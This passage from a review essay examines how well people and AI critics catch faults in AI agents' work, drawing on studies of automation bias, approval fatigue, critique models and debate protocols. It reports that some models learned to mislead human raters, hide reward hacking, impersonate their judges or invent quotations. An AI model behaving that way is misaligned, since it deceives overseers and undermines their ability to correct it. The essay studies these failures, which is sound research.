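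Sunnie Kim and colleagues later tested the effects of explanations and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), where 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also provided sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. These results fit Fok and Weld's argument, since a source gives the reader something to check and a contradiction exposes a fault without extra work by the reader.

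*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) is also broadly consistent with the argument. When an AI marks a suspected tumour on an image or an error in a student's essay, users can judge the marked place for themselves. But tired users may look only at what the AI has marked and miss what it left unmarked. The survey also describes information about the whole system, such as its training data and known weaknesses. One study found that this information reduced automation bias, while others found no effect. If it does help, it does so without users verifying any particular answer, so Fok and Weld's "only" may be too strong. A reviewer who learned that an agent never checks the age of its records would have good reason to check it, even if no plan mentioned the problem.

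The storage plan shows another limit. Its explanation makes the surface checks very easy but doesn't help a reviewer find out whether V is in use. A reviewer who has completed those checks may feel they have verified the plan. An explanation would help much more if it gave the result of a fresh query to the storage system, or even a link that ran one.

### Citations to a wrong source

Citations can increase trust before anyone reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers had citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

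Checking exposes random citations because the cited page doesn't support the answer. But when an agent faithfully cites an outdated inventory, checking can mislead the reviewer, who finds the claim on the page and may mistake evidence of the agent's honesty for evidence about V.

A citation to a wrong source is still useful because it shows the reviewer which record the plan depends on, and that record may include a date or the name of someone to ask. After an accident, the citation also helps investigators find the bad entry and any other plans that relied on it. But people get these benefits by checking where the source's information came from, which takes more work than confirming that the source contains the claim.

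### Training on human approval

People's habits as reviewers can also shape the models they review. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If the raters miss some errors, the training rewards answers with similar errors as if they were correct.

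In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and write computer programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

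The trained models had learned to make errors harder to find, although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. When answering questions, they selected or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments for wrong answers. When writing programs, they produced harder-to-read code that passed the simple tests people tended to run. The short time limit probably made the effect larger, since people with an hour to read the passage would have caught more mistakes, but real reviewers are often in a hurry too.

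These results describe models and methods from 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company said that an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. By then developers were also using more rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was a prominent example of a model trained this way.

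Automatic rewards remove the hurried human rater, but a model can also learn to exploit a weak test. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model in training that made programming tests pass without solving the problems. When they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning them.

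The storage agent's mistake doesn't require any of this, since a model with no tendency to mislead would still have relied on the inventory. But training on approval could make the mistake harder to notice. A rater who can't tell whether V is in use may prefer a confident plan to one that includes the sentence "I have not checked whether anything has been written to V since March". If so, training would teach the model to leave out the sentence the reviewer most needs. Wen and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

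### Experts doing their own work

Some of the evidence above comes from people who knew little about the task and had little reason to care about it. Ziadeh and Knoche argue that this explains much of the disagreement in research on automation bias. Among the studies they collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of those that found it used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but on tasks unlike their normal work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on tasks from their own field.

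This pattern comes from sorting past studies, not from an experiment. The groups of five, two and three also add up to ten instead of nine, so the exact counts are doubtful. Many of the studies that found bias asked people to predict future events, which is harder than judging a present fact, and that difficulty alone could have made people rely more on the AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give experts and novices the same tasks with the same errors.

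Experts can also show strong automation bias in their own work. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience helped a good deal, but the experts' accuracy still fell by almost half when the suggestion was wrong. The airline pilots who shut down a working engine in a simulator were also experts doing a familiar task.

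Expertise probably helps most when it gives a reviewer evidence that the AI didn't supply. A radiologist can examine the image and form an opinion before seeing any suggestion, and Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied less on an AI when they formed their own opinion first. An experienced storage engineer might know that that company's inventories are often months out of date, or might have worked on the migration. But an engineer can't know what is on V today from general skill alone, and one who reads only the plan and the inventory entry has the same evidence as a novice.

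## How often do reviewers catch faults in an agent's work?

How often reviewers catch faults varies widely with the kind of fault, what the reviewer can see, and how common faults are. In the experiments described here, average catch rates range from 14% to 76%. Most of the faults were visible in the material the reviewers had, so these figures are only indirect evidence of how often reviewers catch false premises.

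### Defects that passed the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Each task came with a written brief. Participants could read, edit and run the agent's code and ask the agent questions. Before handing in their work, they had to pass automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functions.

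In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an error that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement in the brief but passed the checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect cases with a usable result (39%).

Few participants simply trusted the checks:

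- In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required minimum.
- In 40, they examined a risk that followed from the task's requirements.
- In 35, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect.
- In 30, they recognised the defect.
- In 26, they fixed it.

Participants fixed two more defects by other means, such as reading the code and editing it directly.

Most of the 43 failures happened early in this sequence. Participants were usually willing to check, but often didn't know what to check. In six failures they ran only the required checks, and in 23 their extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. So in about two thirds of the failures, nobody had chosen a check to test a particular requirement. In five others, participants tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there, in five they misread evidence of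 the defect, and in four they saw the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

The billing task shows the difference. The agent had to write a function that totals a gym member's charges, adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. Its code ignored refunds. With invented amounts, three tests would give these results:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
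|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

Repeating the first test reveals nothing about refunds. The test with a cancelled charge checks a real requirement but can't reveal this defect. Only the refund test can reveal it. To think of that test, a participant must notice that the brief treats refunds and cancellations differently.

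Billing was also the task on which participants did best. Their success varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Tags | Lists "HIIT" and "hiit" as separate tags | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest one made | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed status, not the latest one | 4 of 12 (33%) |
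| Attendance | Drops members from the second class they attend | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Conflicts | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) |

The 39% average therefore depends on the study's mix of six defects. It might have been near 75% if all six had resembled the billing task defect, or near 8% if all six had resembled the last defect.

### Confidence, effort and recent failures

Participants were usually confident even when they missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 on all six tasks, even though success rates ranged from 8% to 75%.

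Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed a silent defect and 3.5 when they did not. A manager may therefore learn more by asking reviewers how carefully they checked a particular piece of work than by asking how sure they are.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed to. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't show that slower reviewers catch more. Fix rates rose with programming skill, from 17% of silent defects for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

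The six tasks came in two rounds of three, and participants saw their results after the first round. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checking about equally often in both rounds but recognised the defect more often in the second. One participant said that failing a task that had seemed fine made them suspect a trap in the questions. Reviewers at work seldom get such feedback unless their organisation plants faults on purpose, because a silent defect may stay hidden for months.

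A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive, since the 11 cases came from six people. If the extra care had worn off, the success rate should have returned to about 39% instead of falling to 9%, so chance probably played a part. Overall, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether or not a visible failure had come earlier in the same round.

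### What silent defects have in common with false premises

In this experiment, the brief was correct, so anyone who compared the code with it carefully enough could have found every defect. A reviewer of the storage plan can't find its faults by comparing it with the inventory and the policy, because it agrees with both.

The checks are similar, though. Reopening the inventory is like rerunning the supplied example, confirming the policy is like testing a cancelled charge, and querying the storage system is like running the refund test. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had a brief that pointed to the right test, and most of them still failed to fix the defect. The storage reviewer has no such guidance and would probably do worse.

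The participants were working on short tasks with nothing at stake, and one said they would have checked more on a serious task. But two thirds of the agent's first attempts contained a defect, a far higher rate than most reviewers see, which should have made the participants more suspicious than usual.

### Assumptions that reviewers overlooked

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about premises. It reports three studies of a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent introduced some false premises on its own, without the researchers planting any.

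In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate, and only three of the six participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay different prices. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Participants could correct this assumption without outside evidence once they knew the agent had made it.

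Another participant read and believed a false entry in the agent's log. The agent had recorded adding three items to an online food order, but the shopping cart in the browser contained only two.

In the next study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

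The final study tested an interface built around such a list. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes per task. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. The difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected when using the old interface.

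The new interface seemed to make people more confident in their mistakes. Participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one, although with so few people the size of this effect is very uncertain. One possible reason is that the new interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's log described as met, even when the log was wrong.

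Listing assumptions could help with the aquarium, because readers can recognise a wrong assumption about where they live. It would help less with V. The line "Assumption: the inventory is up to date" shows reviewers what to check, but most would have to query another system to learn whether the assumption is true.

### Judging a single line of code

Reviewers might do better if they had less to read. Developers could ask an AI to write assertions about what a program should do, then review those instead of the whole program. Assertions are lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on them.

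Each participant saw ten short functions, each with one assertion about its result. One function returned the numbers that two lists had in common, without repeats. The faulty assertion for this function counted a number twice if the number appeared twice in the first list, so the assertion would have rejected a correct result.

Participants accurately judged 74% of correct assertions and 49% of incorrect ones, and their confidence was about the same for both, roughly 4 out of 5. They therefore accepted about 51% of the incorrect assertions. By Bayes's theorem, a participant's acceptance raises the odds that an assertion is correct by a factor of only 1.45 (0.74/0.51). If 80% of an AI's assertions are correct before review, about 85% of those that pass review will be correct.

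Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy overall. Participants were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and more confident with poor explanations than with none. In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. They often compared an assertion with the function's documentation phrase by phrase, which helps explain how they could miss an error in the assertion's logic. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to see.

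### Oversight in everyday work

Interviews and fieldwork show which checks people choose when nobody has designed a test for them, but they can't show how often people catch faults, because nobody knows how many faults there were.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers configured agents before starting, planned with them, watched them work and reviewed the results. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, a shortcut that misses defects the tests don't detect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, highlight another shortcut from these interviews, treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will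 do. But the plan can contain a false premise even if the agent follows it exactly.

Several of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed skipped or gave up on reading an agent's displayed reasoning because it was too long or took too much attention. One said that following it too closely would turn them from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". The objection is sensible, since an agent saves no time if reviewing its work takes as long as doing it. But people who don't read the reasoning may miss a warning that appears only there.

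The computational biologists whom Passi and Singh studied work under better conditions. Because they are testing agents, they choose the tasks in advance, run them under fixed conditions and examine the outputs and logs. On closer review, some results that had seemed complete turned out to depend on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know a system's limits, can see what it is doing and can control it. An approval button gives people some control without helping them know when to refuse.

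Users suspect that they miss serious problems. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents can fail. The failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than users who had not. That may be because experience teaches people what to look for, or because people only know they experienced a failure if they noticed it.

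A supervision strategy can reduce an agent's faults more than it improves reviewers' ability to catch them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied four strategies for supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but participants' success in stopping such actions once they became visible did not improve as much. Whether participants stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgment.

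### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone can't establish it, because it also depends on how many requests deserve approval. Let *q* be the share of requests that are faulty, *a* the share of sound requests that reviewers approve, and *m* the share of faulty requests that they approve:

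approval rate = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *m*

Very different reviewers can produce the same result:

| Reviewer | Faulty requests (*q*) | Sound requests approved (*a*) | Faulty requests approved (*m*) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Catches half the faults | 1% | 97.5% | 50% | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | Any | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The 97% figure also leaves out actions that users are never asked to approve. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

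Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that they give plans more thought than single commands, which is encouraging for a case like the storage plan. But a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch faults either.

To measure *a* and *m* separately, researchers need to know which requests are faulty. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes an experiment in which 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Some unsafe requests broke a rule in an obvious way, such as by naming a forbidden recipient. Others looked harmless until the reviewer connected them with earlier steps, as when an agent asked to send an approved person a file it had built from data the user had said not to share. Each volunteer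 used one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show how earlier steps led to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% |

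Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging the facts may have helped further, but with 20 people per interface, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When an unsafe request depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers with either of those two interfaces approved seven of 30.

These figures also show that an approval rate is a poor measure of the quality of review. If 1% of real requests were unsafe and reviewers behaved as the volunteers did, they would approve about 91% of all requests with the short description and 85% with the best interface. The share of unsafe requests they caught would rise from 45% to 76%, but this would account for only about 0.3 percentage points of the six-point fall in approvals. The rest would come from rejecting more safe requests, so a manager who saw only the approval rate could not tell that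 reviewers were catching more unsafe ones.

Anthropic ran a larger test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the "approval fatigue" described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

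The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the test was about what they approved. Anthropic reported the result to support a commercial decision to make an automatic check the default instead of permission prompts. It did not say how often the testers rejected safe commands. Even so, 13.6% is low for a danger that was visible in the prompt.

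The volunteers who saw only a short description caught 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the testers' rate. The two groups faced different faults and also worked under different conditions. The volunteers had come to judge requests, half of which were unsafe, while the testers were trying to finish a coding task and met one dangerous command among many routine ones. Most people who approve an agent's actions at work are in a position more like the testers'.

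## Can AI-assisted oversight expose a false premise?

Many reviewers in these experiments missed faults because they did not know what to check. Another AI could tell them, and research on scalable oversight offers several methods for this. Most of these methods are meant to catch mistakes in reasoning that a person can't follow. The storage agent's reasoning was valid, and its mistake came from the inventory. A method therefore helps with volume V only if it leads someone to evidence outside the agent's context.

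### Critics that read the same record

A critique model looks for faults in another AI's output and explains them to a judge, who may be a person or another model. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, reported that their critique models caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also described bugs that did not exist.

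*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examined what a critic learns when its reward depends on persuading a judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.) A generator solved a competition-style mathematics problem, a critic argued that the solution was wrong, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the generator gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model learned both roles. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

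Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge by inserting passages that impersonated it, and 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures.

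Some of the critic's objections were good, such as those pointing out skipped steps and unjustified claims in the solution. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because it received more reward for disagreeing. When Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. In early trials without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length.

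A critic can also know the right verdict but fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, a model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the right verdict. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that arguments from critics without such training help a weak judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

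A mathematics problem contains everything a critic needs to check the solution, but the storage plan doesn't. Suppose a critic reads the plan, the inventory entry and the policy, and nothing else. These texts are the same whether V is empty or holds live backups, so the chance that the critic objects is also the same:

P(objection | texts, V in use) = P(objection | texts, V unused)

By Bayes's theorem, the objection then leaves the odds exactly where the texts had put them.

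The critic can still help a reviewer who has misjudged how much evidence the texts provide. It could point out that the entry dates from March and that the agent never looked at V. It could add, from its training, that inventories often go out of date. A reviewer who felt 90% sure that V is unused might lower that estimate to the 0.43 calculated earlier, then decide to query the storage system. A critic with permission to query it could do so itself, as the second agent in ACCORD does before an action runs.

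### Debate and the single disputed claim

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a longer exchange to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where a person should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Each agent looks for the one point that defeats the other's last statement instead of listing all the advantages of both places. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument, and the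 person only has to judge where it ends. The method depends on a hypothesis, which they state openly, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

Debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. Suppose an agent claims that 1,024 volumes are all unused, and its opponent knows of an exception. The opponent says which half of the list contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds they are arguing about one volume, and the judge only has to check that one.

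Irving and colleagues make the same point with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge who can do only quick checks and looks at answers directly can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger and that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues treat this result as an analogy because real debaters are not perfect.

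A debate can also narrow down to a premise. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes only the step that calls a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system uses a different version. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the code.

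That lookup is a premise check, and a similar debate could expose the false entry for V. The agent would cite the inventory, the opponent would say that it might be out of date, and the judge would query the storage system. The opponent would give the judge a good idea of what to check, which many participants in the coding experiment lacked.

But the judge must still make the query, because the agent wins if the judge only rereads the inventory. Similarly, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. Irving and colleagues recognise this limit and let debaters reveal parts of a document or picture that the judge hasn't seen, but say that this works only if the revealed part "cannot be a lie".

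Their own experiment met this condition. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued for different readings of it by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, a third program that saw only those pixels. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change any. From six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In debates with six pixels, the honest side won for 88.9% of the images, even though the researchers counted an image as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. The false inventory entry is like a picture altered before the debate. With such a picture, both sides would have revealed altered pixels and the judge could not have noticed.

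### Errors that neither side can locate

In the example with 1,024 volumes, the opponent knew where the exception was. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that debate can fail when both sides know an argument contains an error but neither knows where. In their debates between people, many about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

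Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller primes, but finding those primes is extremely hard. An honest debater cites the test. A dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof that the test works must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this trick, but they could not find a reliable way to tell honest from dishonest arguments in the physics debates.

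To build such an argument, the debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, then defends it with more claims of the same kind. After many steps, the argument probably contains some false claims, but nobody knows which ones.

Random checks rarely find a single error in a long argument. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough for such checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

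A similar problem can arise with records. Suppose an agent proposes to delete 1,000 volumes, and its opponent knows that inventories are usually wrong about a few entries. The opponent can't say which entries are wrong, so the debate may never reach V. But a program could quickly query all 1,000 volumes, whereas nobody can try every possible factor of RSA-2048. When a machine can look up the premises, the difficulty is mainly whether anyone runs the queries. The problem is much more serious when each premise takes an expert a day to check.

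### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. It works like this:

1. The prover states a conclusion and breaks the argument for it into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities that the claims are true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

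In each round, the prover's reward is proportional to:

direction × (outcome − estimate)

The direction is +1 if the prover says the estimate is too low and −1 if too high. The outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. In the last round, the outcome comes from the person's judgment. In earlier rounds, it comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of claims, so the reward depends on whether the estimator has been consistent.

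Suppose the prover makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so the average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The prover therefore gains nothing, on average, from an argument so confusing that neither side can find the false claim. In the older form of debate, an opponent who had to pick the false claim would find it only one time in ten.

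Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. The guarantee for the honest prover holds only if it can answer every claim in its own argument and the argument is stable, which means that small errors in the claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. They measure stability with a number *ρ*. If each claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of being wrong.

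For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority would change only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies turned out to be wrong. For this argument, *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are.

If no stable argument exists, the estimator can defeat a correct conclusion by giving low probabilities to many claims, so the protocol errs on the side of caution. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake that an earlier definition of stability had caused in the main theorem. The results are mathematical, and the paper reports no experiments with AI models. The proof limits each round to a few claims because its bound on the estimator's work grows at least eightfold with each additional claim.

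This method helps little with the storage plan. When a plan needs all four of its premises to be true, a chance *ε* of error in each can add up to 4*ε* for the conclusion, so *ρ* is 4, the worst possible value for four claims. The protocol then has no clear advantage over challenging premises at random, and a reviewer can check all four instead.

The proof also assumes that the person's final judgment is correct. If the person relies on a false inventory entry to judge the claim "V is unused", the protocol will reward the debaters for agreeing with that entry.

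### The newest debate experiments

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review earlier studies in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and note that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

Their own experiments included 507 people and covered ten subjects in science and technology that most people know little about. About half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one of the two statements, which could be the false one. Carro and colleagues also ran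 the debates with older or smaller AI models as judges. The table shows some of the results. The AI judges in the table were not given any beliefs beforehand.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
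| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, as could the small change in the comparison group. The other changes in the table are probably real.

For people, the gain from debate is encouraging but modest. They began less accurate than if they had guessed, which left plenty of room for improvement, and they were still wrong 42% of the time afterwards. Judging from the percentages, the debate group probably had about 90 people and the comparison group about 80, few enough that the difference between their final scores could also be due to chance.

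Confidence predicted accuracy better here than in the coding experiments. Across the debate and group discussion conditions, 61.3% of people's judgments after a debate were correct. Of the judgments made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence, 75% were correct, but these made up only 27.6% of the total.

Discussion among copies of one AI model could make their answers worse. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed several models, judges in the minority gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The difference between the panels fits the evidence that similar models share errors.

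The debaters in this study brought in outside evidence because Claude Opus 4.5 had learned about supersonic aircraft and the other subjects in training. Two debaters with only the storage agent's context would have no such knowledge of V.

### What happens when people check the answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who knew that an AI was usually right and which answer it preferred. Most reviewers of an agent's plan are in that position.

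In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again, without looking anything up elsewhere. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's original answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

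Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but a participant who always accepted the model's original answer would have scored 75%. People who read both arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%, and the planned analysis found no overall benefit from the arguments. The arguments did help on questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, so the finding needs confirmation. It makes sense, because people who read both arguments moved less far towards the model's answer.

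Each participant had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants (38%) still answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, combined the model's replies to work out the answer, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model whose false beliefs are consistent. It would also fail with the storage agent, which would report the same inventory entry however a reviewer asked about V.

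The 106 freelancers in the second study could use outside evidence. Each worked through 48 similar questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.

The list did not help. People who had it scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a layperson in a useful direction. Ten other people, who searched the web without seeing an AI's answer, also averaged 73%. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

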